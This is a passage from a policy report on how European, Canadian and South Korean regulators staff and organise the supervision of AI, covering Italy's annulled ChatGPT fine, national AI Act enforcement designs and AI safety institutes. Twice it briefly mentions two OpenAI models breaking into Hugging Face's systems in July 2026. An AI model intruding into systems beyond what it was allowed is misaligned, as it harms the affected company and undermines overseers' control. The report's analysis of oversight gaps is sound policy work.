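Procedure can also hold an authority back. PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, reports that Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000. The authority attributed much of this to a penalty procedure that still uses paper originals and duplicates, so more lawyers would help only up to a point. It has asked parliament to change the law.

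### Lawyers and engineers

The EDPB's staffing tables give one total per authority, without separating lawyers from engineers. Brave's *Europe’s governments are failing the GDPR* (2020) was an early attempt to count "tech specialists", meaning investigators whose training or role was mainly technical. Brave makes a privacy-focused web browser, so it had a commercial interest in strict enforcement. According to The Irish Times' *GDPR at risk of failing due to underfunding of regulators, study finds*, only five national authorities had more than ten tech specialists, and seven had two or fewer.

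Silicon UK's *GDPR ‘At Risk Of Failing’ Due To Lack Of Resources* gives figures for two of the better-equipped authorities. The British one had 22 specialists, about 3 percent of its staff. Ireland's had 21, about one in seven of the 145 staff it reported for 2020, and was leading 127 cross-border cases because Google, Facebook and others have their European headquarters there. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, published its own count in 2021. These counts are now out of date, and there does not seem to be a newer one that covers every authority.

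The best later evidence comes from *GDPR in practice* (2024), for which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) conducted 70 interviews at the authorities of all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. FRA usually spoke separately to the head of the authority, an official in charge of international cooperation, and one who handled complaints or investigations. This revealed disagreements that a questionnaire filled in by management would have missed. At two authorities, legal officers said they could not open certain investigations for lack of resources, while their managers thought the resources were sufficient.

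Interviewees in almost ten states said they had too few IT experts, and one authority had only two. Authorities in at least eight states had trouble hiring people who understood both IT and data protection. The usual reasons were low pay and general civil service competitions, which tend to select generalists. Several authorities trained specialists and then lost them to private companies within a few years. In four states, budget officials refused an increase on the ground that the authority's functions had not changed, which was a decision about priorities.

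One authority almost always referred organisations that asked for advice on new technology to the EDPB's guidelines. In terms of absorptive capacity, it could acquire guidance and pass it on but not adapt it to a particular case. Interviewees in two states said they lacked the equipment to supervise AI. FRA did about half of its fieldwork before most people had heard of ChatGPT, so its findings give a fair picture of the authorities' condition when ChatGPT arrived.

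The EDPB has responded by sharing specialists through its Support Pool of Experts, which pays outsiders to write tools and reports that all the authorities can use. The EDPB's annual report for 2025, *Clarity in action* (2026), lists an expert's study of how to supervise complex algorithms and another on privacy risks in language models, with worked examples such as a customer service chatbot. This is a sensible way to spread scarce skills across thirty countries, but it can be slow. The study on algorithms was finished in March 2024 and published in January 2025. An authority also still needs someone on staff who can use such a study to question a developer's engineers.

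The EDPB's secretariat had only 47 staff in 2025. Isabelle Vereecken, who runs it, said she would advise her 2018 self to ask for more posts from the start. The AI Office is now at a similar stage.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. It cited the leak, the lack of a clear legal basis for using people's data, poor information for users and the absence of age checks. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so each national authority could act for its own residents without waiting for another. OpenAI then cut off access from Italy.

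Wery (2023), a lawyer, called the order rushed and thinly reasoned in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, published the next day, and argued that it missed the fundamental questions AI raises under the GDPR. The haste is hard to dispute, but the claim that the order missed the fundamental questions now looks weaker. The Garante raised the legal basis for training on personal data at the outset, and this became the main issue for every other authority.

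On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and gave OpenAI a list of requirements, including a public information campaign in the Italian media. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced an age check. The Garante had fewer than 150 staff, and it took about a month to get these changes made to a product with a worldwide market.

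According to the same commentary, European regulators helped push OpenAI into setting up a European presence. The dates only partly support this claim. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, so the order cannot have caused that step.

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened their own investigations that spring, and in April the EDPB formed a task force to coordinate them. Its May 2024 report offered only "preliminary views" because the investigations were still going on. A Cross-Border Data Forum contributor recalls an official from one authority announcing that its decision on OpenAI was ready and about to appear. By March 2026 that authority had not published it, and only Italy's had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

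Italy's decision is dated 2 November 2024, and the Garante announced it that December. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month awareness campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described it as the first fine against generative AI under the law. The Garante found that OpenAI had:

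- failed to notify it of the March 2023 leak
- trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis
- told users too little about what it did with their data
- had no proper age checks
- failed to run the information campaign ordered in 2023

### Why the fine did not survive

On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision. Its reasons, published in May, concern only which authority was entitled to decide. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main establishment in an EU country answers to that country's authority for its cross-border activities. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's main establishment and became its lead authority.

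The Garante argued that the rule covered only breaches that were still continuing, and that OpenAI had committed its breaches before it had an Irish base. The judge rejected this because a court would then have to examine the merits of a case just to find out who could hear it. He relied instead on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which says that if a company sets up a main establishment while a case is open, the case moves to the authority there, and only a final decision fixes which authority is competent. Italy's final decision came almost nine months too late. The court did not rule on OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, so it did not decide whether the company was at fault.

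Staffing may have contributed to what looks like a problem of legal power. The Garante had ten and a half months between its emergency order and the Irish takeover. According to PPC Land's timeline, it asked OpenAI for further information on 6 October 2023, almost six months after lifting the ban. OpenAI answered in late November, and the Garante filed formal charges on 26 January 2024, twenty days before the takeover. A larger team might have asked its questions in May and finished by the winter. But the steps from charges to decision took another nine months, and companies are entitled to most of those steps. The Garante also had a choice, unrelated to staffing, about whether to continue after February 2024. It carried on, while other authorities sent their files to Dublin as instructed in the 2019 opinion.

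In principle, Ireland now handles any case against OpenAI over the launch. Ireland has imposed more in GDPR fines than any other country, about €2.8 billion by 2024. The Austrian privacy group noyb, a frequent opponent of the Irish authority, says the authority has collected only 0.6 percent of its fines against large companies, with much of the rest under appeal. Ireland has also been slow. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against it over a complaint about Meta filed the day the GDPR took effect.

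Countries outside the EU's arrangement did not have this problem. In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent. Italy can still act against companies that have no main establishment in the EU. In July, the Garante fined the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, partly for appointing its EU representative late, according to the Italian news agency Radiocor.

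### What the Garante could examine

Investigators could make all five findings against OpenAI without testing a model. They can establish whether a company reported a leak, or what its privacy notice says, from documents, the sign-up page and the company's answers to questions. Even the finding on training data depended on whether OpenAI had worked out a legal justification beforehand, which investigators can check in its records. Lawyers, who make up most of the authorities' staff, can do nearly all of this work.

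Other complaints dealt more directly with the model's behaviour. A Polish security researcher, Lukasz Olejnik, complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his life, and in April 2024 noyb filed a similar complaint in Austria about accuracy. To decide such a case properly, an authority needs to know how often the model makes false statements about real people and whether the developer can correct them. No authority had published an answer to these technical questions by March 2026.

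The GDPR also lets authorities enter a company's premises and inspect its equipment, which is a strong power against an organisation in Italy, such as a hospital in Milan. But OpenAI's engineers and training computers were outside Italy, so the Garante had to rely on what the company chose to tell it under the threat of another ban.

### From personal data to dangerous models

The authorities' experience with general-purpose AI is partly applicable to safety supervision. It shows that a mid-sized state can get a foreign developer to change a product if it controls access to its own market and is willing to close it. Ireland has obtained such changes without a fine. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and when it resumed almost a year later it had added clearer notices and a better way to object. In August 2024 the Irish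 authority asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

Data protection authorities' record on cooperation is also useful for AI regulators, though it is mixed. In 2025, 32 authorities across Europe joined a coordinated check of how organisations handle requests to delete data, and 764 organisations answered. Authorities also often ask each other for help informally, and the Commission's 2024 count put the number of such requests at about 12,300. But by late 2023, more than five years after the GDPR took effect, authorities had started only five joint investigations, involving seven member states. Most authorities that had never used joint investigations told the EDPB that they had not needed them, while a few blamed a lack of staff or obstacles in national law. Authorities evidently find it much easier to ask the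 same questions in parallel than to investigate one case together.

For frontier models, the AI Act avoids the dispute that undid the Italian fine, because a developer cannot remove its case from the AI Office's jurisdiction by opening a subsidiary in Dublin.

However, the authorities' findings are of very little use for judging whether a model is dangerous. A developer could document a legal basis for every record in its training data, run perfect age checks, and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A chatbot that breaks all these rules could also be no use to an attacker. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, a data protection authority could have asked whether the intruders reached any personal data and whether Hugging Face had secured it properly. It would have had no reason to ask why the models broke in or whether later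 models would do the same.

Data protection has some overlap with AI safety. Companies must assess the risks to people before they use personal data in ways likely to cause serious harm, and an authority can interpret that duty fairly broadly. In the Character.AI case the Garante also found weaknesses in the safeguards for minors, which comes close to regulating how a chatbot treats its users. Testing whether a model can be made to reproduce personal data from its training is one data protection task that does require an engineer. Testers who look for such leaks use many of the same methods as those who try to break a model's safeguards. An authority that hired people to look for leaks would have a few staff who could at least follow a safety evaluation, though the figures from Brave and FRA suggest that most authorities have not hired them.

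A government could try to use data protection law to block a model it considers unsafe, since almost every large model has processed personal data. Italy's continuing ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek shows that the law can block a service. But the order must be based on a data protection breach, and a court could annul an order issued on any other grounds. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, and a ban on its service does not affect copies already running on computers in Italy.

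## Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain: many regulators or one agency

Most EU countries have a single national authority to enforce the GDPR. Enforcement of the AI Act is harder to assign, because AI is used in toys, loans, lifts and courtrooms, and each of these areas already has its own regulator. Ireland shared the work among 15 existing bodies, the Netherlands proposes to use ten, and Spain built a new agency. A government that divides the work keeps inspectors who know hospitals or banks, but it must then decide where to put the few people who can examine the inner workings of an AI system.

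The Act limits the choice between many regulators and one agency. *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026), an April letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, explains that the Act assigns supervision of AI in regulated products and financial institutions to the bodies that already supervise them. A state may depart from this only if it can justify doing so. For policing, migration, courts and elections, the Act also requires a degree of independence that an ordinary agency under a ministry may lack. A country that wants one AI regulator will therefore probably end up with several. It can freely decide only who supervises the remaining fields, such as recruitment software and school admissions, and which bodies employ the specialists.

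### Ireland's fifteen regulators

By mid-September 2025 the Irish government had designated 15 authorities, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI office to be central authority for EU act* (2025). The government also promised to set up a central office by 2 August 2026 to coordinate them.

Ireland named its authorities well before it gave them powers. In May 2026, the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'* reported that officials were still preparing the legislation to empower the regulators, and that the future AI Office had a "skeleton staff". A speaker quoted in the article counted 13 competent authorities, four notifying authorities and nine bodies that protect fundamental rights. The first two figures match the earlier total of 15 if two bodies both supervise products and approve the certifiers.

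Ireland then moved fast. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) announced on 17 June that the government had agreed to publish the bill, and the president signed it on 21 July. Ireland had taken over the presidency of the Council of the EU at the start of July, and it would have been awkward for its ministers to chair talks on digital law while Ireland had no AI enforcement law of its own.

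The new act lets the regulators escalate from compliance notices to bans and seizures, and then to fines or prosecution, subject to independent adjudication and the courts. It also amends older laws so that the Central Bank and the consumer protection commission can impose penalties for breaches of the AI Act. The government planned more legislation for the autumn because the EU had changed the AI Act in the meantime.

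The AI Office of Ireland is mainly a coordinator. According to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), it is the country's single point of contact, promotes a consistent reading of the Act, supports joint investigations and gives the other authorities "centralised access to technical expertise". It is also supposed to drive innovation and adoption. If the office is short of staff, its chief executive will have to choose between helping companies and helping inspectors.

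The department expected the office to be operational by 2 August. By 5 August it had a chief executive, a chair and six board members, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Mary Doyle first chair of Ireland’s AI Office* (2026). The chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the council that regulates Ireland's doctors, and Doyle was a senior civil servant. Their experience suits a coordinating body, but they still have to find engineers. The department gave no staff numbers or budget when it announced the office. "Access to technical expertise" could mean a laboratory, a contract with a university, or two staff members who know which outside experts to consult.

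### The Dutch plan for ten

The Dutch spent much longer on their design. The government asked the data protection authority (AP) and the RDI, an inspectorate for telecoms and digital infrastructure, to work it out. They consulted some twenty other regulators, according to the Dutch technology news site Computable. The group sent interim advice in November 2023 and May 2024, and final advice, AP and RDI's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), in November 2024. The government then took more than 17 months to publish a draft law, which adopted most of the advice. It appeared in April 2026, over eight months after the EU's deadline.

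The draft divides the fields as follows:

| Field | Proposed Dutch regulator |
|---|---|
| Products such as machines, toys, lifts and medical devices | Five existing inspectorates, for consumer products, labour, transport, health and digital infrastructure (RDI) |
| Critical infrastructure | RDI or the transport inspectorate |
| Financial institutions | The financial markets authority (AFM) and the central bank (DNB) |
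| Courts | The procurator general at the Supreme Court, and the head of the Council of State's judicial division |
| Most other high-risk uses, most banned practices and the labelling rules | AP |

The RDI would be the single point of contact and would coordinate the rest with the AP. A separate AP board member would be responsible for AI, and the AP could not make any AI decision without that member's consent. The AP's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, welcomed the bill in Security Management's *EU AI Act Nederlandse toezichthouders AP en RDI krijgen sleutelrol*.

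The regulators had attached conditions to their advice. They wrote that they could take on new tasks only with enough money and staff, that the same applied to inspectorates with no formal role under the Act, and that they needed a clear legal basis for sharing information. They also admitted that some boundaries would stay unclear. The AP and RDI could not say, for example, whether the labour inspectorate, which supervises factory machines, or the food authority, which supervises food, would be responsible if the AI in a machine failed and the machine produced unsafe food.

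The Dutch financial markets authority (AFM) has given the most precise account of what the work would take. In late April, finance minister Eelco Heinen asked it to test whether the draft was workable, and it responded with its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), dated 11 June. The AFM had planned four full-time posts for AI supervision between 2025 and 2028 but now considers that too few, although it did not give a new number. It licenses about 6,600 firms, most of them small advisers and brokers, and would also check some AI rules at about 340 banks, insurers and pension funds that the central bank licenses. With four posts, each person would cover more than 1,700 firms.

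Many of those firms probably use no AI that the Act covers, so the ratio overstates the load. But the work is also new to the AFM, which wrote that it can reuse almost nothing from its existing product supervision for credit-scoring models. It may have to approve companies' test plans in advance, which it does not do under financial law, and build a reporting point for serious incidents at a cost it cannot yet estimate.

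The AFM found the law workable on certain conditions, but objected to how the draft divides work between it and the central bank. If a bank customer complains about a misleading chatbot, the AFM handles the complaint, but the fault may lie in an AI system that the central bank supervises. The two also have to agree on whether a credit model counts as high-risk, since each supervises some lenders under the same rule. The draft gives the AFM no power to publish warnings or penalties under the AI Act, though the AFM considers such publicity one of its more effective tools.

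Funding for the new work is still unsettled. The government's letter left open whether regulators would get extra money or have to move it from other work, and it said the bill could go to parliament only once it was fully funded. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the finance ministry's September budget papers cut the AP's budget for 2027 to €56.8 million, €3.1 million (about 5 percent) less than in 2026. The AP is due to receive the largest share of the new work, though money for AI supervision may still arrive with the bill. The AFM has more room in its budget because it passes its costs on to the firms it supervises.

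MPs from five parties pressed the government on these points in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). The Christian Democrats asked how the government would stop tasks from becoming legal duties that nobody has the staff to carry out. The liberal VVD complained that the government had described but not justified its choice to spread supervision. JA21, a right-wing party, asked which regulator prevails when two disagree and what the coordinators can do to enforce coordination.

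The Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, the ministry's digital policy department, planned to bring the bill back to the cabinet around the summer of 2026. It would then go to the Council of State for advice, back to the cabinet, and on to both houses of parliament, so Dutch regulators were unlikely to get their powers before 2027. Until then, the AFM cannot enforce even the bans already in force. The delay was at least partly a choice, because the government had said that it preferred careful design to meeting the deadline and accepted being late. The AP's budget suggests that the treasury has not yet settled whether the regulators will have the capacity to do the work once they get their powers.

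### Spain's agency

Spain's government approved the statute of the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) by royal decree in August 2023, about a year before the AI Act entered into force. The agency is based in A Coruña, in the north-west, and began work in June 2024. As a state agency, it hires through public competitions and pays within limits set by the government, so it will probably struggle to keep IT experts, as the data protection authorities do.

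AESIA's main output by the end of 2025 was 16 guides explaining to companies how to meet the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management and human oversight. The guides drew on work in a regulatory sandbox, for which Spain had selected 12 high-risk AI systems. Writing them took staff who understood the requirements well enough to turn them into instructions, though it took no power over companies. In terms of absorptive capacity, AESIA reached the stage of adapting knowledge for others to use, which Austria's Service Desk does not appear to have reached.

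Spain's agency lacked a law on penalties. The constitution requires a statute to define offences and punishments, so the government could create the agency by decree but could not set its fines that way. The cabinet approved a draft law in March 2025, but it was still unfinished in June 2026. More engineers at the agency in A Coruña would not have sped it up, because the coalition had no majority of its own in Congress, which slows any bill, and deputies also had a reason to wait for the amended Act.

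The draft would divide supervision among several regulators. It would give biometric and border systems to the data protection agency, court systems to the judiciary's governing council, election systems to the electoral board, and credit and insurance systems to the financial supervisors. AESIA would supervise the rest. Its position would resemble that of the Dutch AP, except that its staff would work only on AI, while the AP must also handle a heavy load of complaints.

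### What fragmentation costs

Dutch politicians worry about fragmentation, where the work is so divided that nobody can get a common decision. The classic treatment is *Implementation* (1973) by the American political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky. They studied why a federal programme to create jobs for unemployed people in Oakland, California, achieved so little when hardly anyone opposed it, and counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. If each of *n* bodies independently agrees with probability *p*, the chance that all of them agree is *p*^*n*. Even if each agreement has a probability of 0.95, the chance of getting all 70 is about 3 in 100.

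If each regulator independently had a 0.95 probability of agreeing to a proposal, ten Dutch regulators would all agree with a probability of about 0.60, and 15 Irish regulators with a probability of about 0.46. A proposal that needed every Irish regulator's agreement would fail more often than not.

Elinor Bowen replied in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982) that one refusal seldom ends the matter, because officials can ask again. If a body refuses each request with probability 0.05, it refuses both times with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If asked up to twice, each body therefore agrees with probability 0.9975, and all 15 agree with probability about 0.96. The table also covers less cooperative bodies.

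| Chance that a body agrees when asked | 10 bodies, one try | 10 bodies, two tries | 15 bodies, one try | 15 bodies, two tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

A second try prevents almost all failures when each body is very likely to agree, and far fewer when agreement is less likely. If each body has a 0.80 chance of agreeing on each try, a process that needs all 15 to agree still fails nearly half the time after the second try.

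All these figures assume that one body's answer doesn't affect another's and that a body's second answer doesn't depend on its first. Neither assumption holds very well for the Dutch regulators, whose consent all depends on the budget. If all ten would say yes with the money and no without it, they behave like a single body, and the chance that they all agree on the first try is 0.95 rather than 0.60. But asking again is then useless until the finance ministry changes its mind. Bowen's remedy works best when a refusal comes from a misunderstanding, a badly worded draft or a busy week, and worst when it comes from a lack of money. The Dutch regulators brought up funding in nearly every document they wrote.

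Repeat requests also take time. The AFM took about six weeks to answer the request for a workability test. If the ministry asks all ten regulators at once, a second round adds roughly another six weeks, however many refused. Asking them one after another would take more than a year for a single round. Because regulators can answer in parallel, their number adds less delay than the number of stages that must happen in sequence, such as cabinet, Council of State, lower house and upper house.

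The Dutch record supports this reading. More than twenty regulators, all with some reason to protect their own territory, agreed on a design within about a year, settling parts of it in three stages. The government then took 17 months, during which it fell, to send the letter in the name of seven ministries. Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic applies to this delay at least as well as to the regulators' negotiations. Spain had to set up only one new agency but has waited just as long for its law, because parliament also has to agree.

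The model also overstates the problem once supervision has begun. In Ireland, one authority can take an unsafe toy off the market without the agreement of all 15 regulators. A credit model at a Dutch bank might need the AFM, the central bank and the AP to agree. If each has a 0.95 chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agree on the first try is 0.86. Only a few matters need every regulator to agree, such as a common reading of what counts as high-risk.

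Having more regulators helps with spotting problems. Suppose that each of ten regulators has a 20 percent chance of noticing that a widely used AI model is giving dangerous answers. If they look independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. A single agency would have to be very observant to match that. These numbers are only an illustration, and noticing the problem does not help if the regulator has nobody to tell.

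### Sector knowledge and scarce specialists

The case for many regulators is that most harm from AI depends on where people use it. An inspector who has visited hospitals for ten years knows what happens on a ward when a triage tool ranks a patient wrongly, whom to ask for the logs, and which explanations to doubt. The inspector also has an existing legal relationship with the hospital. In the Netherlands, the consumer authority can act against an algorithm that deceives customers, and the AP against one that misuses personal data, without waiting for the AI law. Until the bill passes, these older powers are most of what Dutch regulators can use against harmful AI.

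The case for one agency is that few people can test AI systems, and they are expensive to hire. Suppose a country of five million can attract twelve of them. Spread over ten regulators, that is about one each. That person would have no colleague to check their work, would spend half the week explaining AI to lawyers, and would leave the regulator without a tester if they took a job at a bank. In a single agency, the same twelve could run a laboratory and keep it running when one of them resigned.

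In the Netherlands, the AP and RDI concluded in their advice that not every inspectorate whose field touches AI could be equipped as a market surveillance authority. The government agreed, adding that each would have had to build up expertise in both AI and product supervision, and gave most of the remaining fields to the AP. For products, the RDI would provide specialist back-up to inspectorates that lack the knowledge or would find it inefficient to acquire it. While preparing the advice, the RDI already had a working laboratory for AI safety and security, and argued that no regulator could supervise AI alone.

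Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain are all heading for several supervisors around one technical centre, although Ireland and the Netherlands started from many regulators and Spain from a single agency. They differ mainly in how much the centre may do by itself. Ireland's AI Office coordinates and advises. The Dutch RDI could also take cases that cross the boundaries between product inspectorates, and under Spain's draft, AESIA would supervise companies directly.

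A shared centre has two weaknesses. The sector regulators must share its time, so somebody has to decide whether a bank's credit model or a hospital's scanner comes first, and none of the three governments has explained who would. A regulator also needs to know enough to ask the centre a sensible question. The AP and RDI therefore made it a principle that every authority must be able to judge the effect of AI in its own field before it turns to the RDI. Even with a shared centre, each inspectorate still needs some staff who understand AI, though not a whole team.

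### Which design suits which job

A new AI agency is least useful for protecting the state's own systems and critical services. Hospitals, grid operators and cybersecurity agencies have to do that work, and the sector regulators that already inspect their networks are well placed to check it. A technical body that knows both AI and networks can help by turning a general warning into instructions. The RDI has done this with the Dutch cybersecurity centre, issuing guidance on how to introduce systems built on general-purpose models without creating new vulnerabilities. The Irish and Dutch designs suit this job better than the Spanish one, provided they include the cybersecurity agency.

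Having several regulators also works better for supervising organisations that use AI in sectors such as finance and medicine, where a regulator already knows the firms. A single body is better for uses that cross every sector. Any employer can buy recruitment software, for example, so a labour inspector, a school inspector and a bank supervisor would each see only some of its use. The Dutch division of responsibilities follows this pattern fairly closely, and the main doubt about it concerns the AP's budget.

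Testing models, or judging the tests that others have run, calls for one team. The European AI Office handles frontier models, so national regulators need less expertise, but they still need a few people who can read an evaluation, see what it left out, and tell a hospital inspector what it means for a triage tool. If ten regulators had one specialist each, they would duplicate this work and probably reach different conclusions. On paper, Spain's AESIA is the best placed of the three because its staff work only on AI. Ireland's office could do the same job if the government gives it engineers as well as a board.

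AI incident reports need a single collection point that shares them with the sector regulators. The AFM is preparing to build a reporting point for its own firms. If every regulator does the same, the bank supervisor, the health inspectorate and the AP could each receive reports of a fault in the same underlying model without knowing about the others. Staff at a shared desk, at the RDI or the Irish AI Office, might notice the pattern. They would also have to pass each report back to the inspector who can act on it, since they could not, for example, shut down a hospital scanner themselves. The obstacle is partly legal. The AFM works under stricter secrecy rules than most Dutch regulators, and it has asked the government to write those rules into the new law, along with a clear right to share confidential AI information with supervisors abroad.

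## Canada and South Korea: AI safety institutes with and without a binding law

The Irish, Dutch and Spanish plans all rely on a small technical centre that other public bodies can consult. Canada and South Korea each opened one in November 2024 and called it an AI safety institute, the usual name for a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, generally without power to enforce rules. Both countries are mid-sized, with about 41 million people in Canada and 52 million in South Korea. Both have strong AI researchers but no developer of frontier models. South Korea has had a binding AI law since 22 January 2026, while Canada has only a voluntary code.

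### Canada's institute

Canada's institute mostly funds research. Its small office in the federal innovation department handles policy and international work, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. The government gave the institute C$50 million over five years, about 2 percent of the C$2.4 billion AI package in the 2024 budget (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024).

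Two organisations manage the research. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that also runs much of the national AI strategy, pays university researchers to work on questions they propose. The National Research Council, the government's research organisation, runs projects the government chooses. Academica's *Canada launches AI-focused institute* puts CIFAR's share at C$27 million, which is more than half the total if it comes out of the same C$50 million.

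By late 2025 CIFAR had funded ten short projects and two longer ones, one on fake audio, images and documents in the courts and the other on AI models that work badly for speakers of minority dialects. The National Research Council had started 13 projects on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots, autonomous AI agents and methods of evaluating models. Only some of this work would help an official judge whether a new frontier model is dangerous.

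The institute was slow to start testing. When it opened, a senior official told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that the government had not decided which risks to check for or whether to test models before release. The institute has since joined testing exercises with other countries' institutes, contributing evaluations in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. It also has a research and testing agreement with Cohere, the Canadian developer, whose models are below the frontier. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that by the summer of 2026 the National Research Council was advertising for people to evaluate frontier models.

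Canada's AI safety institute has published little under its own name. With partner institutes, it released test results and an inventory of risk assessment tools in February 2025, and a research agenda on AI-generated content that July. Its first blog post, on what evaluators should disclose about their tests, appeared on 8 July 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. That was 20 months after the launch. These publications probably understate the institute's work, because academics who receive CIFAR grants publish under their own names.

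In June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy called "AI for All". *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, includes another C$50 million for the institute to track new risks, do technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". The strategy does not specify how many years the money covers.

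Three months later the government announced three times as much, C$150 million, for LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build a new kind of AI model. Germany is providing a further €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). There is a case for the Canadian grant, since Canada has more good researchers than influence over American developers, and a safer design would be useful everywhere. But the grant will not help a Canadian official who has to assess a model from OpenAI or Google this year.

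Schwab and colleagues write that the institute has since become the "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute", but they probably confused it with the international network of institutes, of which Canada is a founding member. The Canadian government still used the institute's original name in October 2026, and the new name matches the one that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives for the network.

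### The voluntary code and incident reports

In September 2023 the Canadian government published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or run advanced generative AI, intended as a stopgap while parliament considered a binding AI bill. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, but the code remained in place. Companies that sign it promise to test their systems, monitor for harmful uses after release and keep a record of reported incidents.

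A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. The expert also did not expect the government to move to a general AI law, and attributed this to the government's priority of helping companies bring AI to market.

Canada is one of eight jurisdictions in that study with no duty to report serious AI incidents. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken into a Vancouver company instead, the company might have had to tell the privacy commissioner about any breach of personal data. But no AI rule would have required OpenAI to tell the institute anything, and the institute could not have demanded the logs.

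The 2026 strategy does not fill this gap. Its safety chapter lists incident reporting among the things that help people decide which AI systems to trust, but none of the chapter's six actions creates a duty to report. One of the six is a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products. Test results might then matter commercially to companies that want the label, though a frontier developer with hundreds of millions of users can probably do without it.

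Canada can also learn about incidents through Britain. On 13 October 2026 the two countries renewed a partnership that covers information on frontier risks and possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) adds that sensitive reports may travel through Five Eyes channels, the intelligence-sharing arrangement among Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Canada would learn of an incident this way only if Britain knew about it and chose to pass it on.

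### What South Korea's law requires

South Korea's institute opened inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics and telecoms research institute, with plans for about 30 staff. It does research and evaluations and, like Canada's, has no enforcement powers. The Ministry of Science and ICT holds those powers and is also responsible for promoting the Korean AI industry.

The ministry enforces the AI Framework Act, often called the AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) lists three kinds of AI that the Act covers: "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care or hiring; generative AI, whose output companies must label; and "high-performance" AI, which is close to what the literature calls frontier AI. Officials described the safety duties for high-performance AI as a world first. They were the first in any single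 country, but the EU's duties for the most capable models had applied since August 2025.

A company whose model counts as high-performance must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life. It must also run a system for detecting and handling safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. The Act does not mention biological weapons, loss of control over AI or any other catastrophic risk by name. Schwab and colleagues found only broader categories in it, such as critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability. Developers therefore have a lot of freedom to decide which risks to assess.

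Under the government's enforcement decree for the Act, the high-performance duties apply only to models that were trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, are at the state of the art, and could have severe effects. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and a model that crosses it counts as posing systemic risk unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore normally face the EU's strictest duties but none of South Korea's high-performance duties.

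The Korean threshold is the same one Schwab and colleagues used to define a mid-sized state. No company based in South Korea had reached it by July 2026, so for now the Act's frontier safety duties apply only to foreign developers. Korean industry therefore has little reason to object to the duties, but a Korean ministry will find it hard to check whether those developers comply.

South Korea requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country so that the government has someone to deal with. According to the International Trade Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, the rule applies to companies that meet any one of three thresholds: worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of a million daily users in South Korea over three months. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and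 Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* names two of the companies covered. A representative can receive letters and orders, but the engineers and the model stay abroad.

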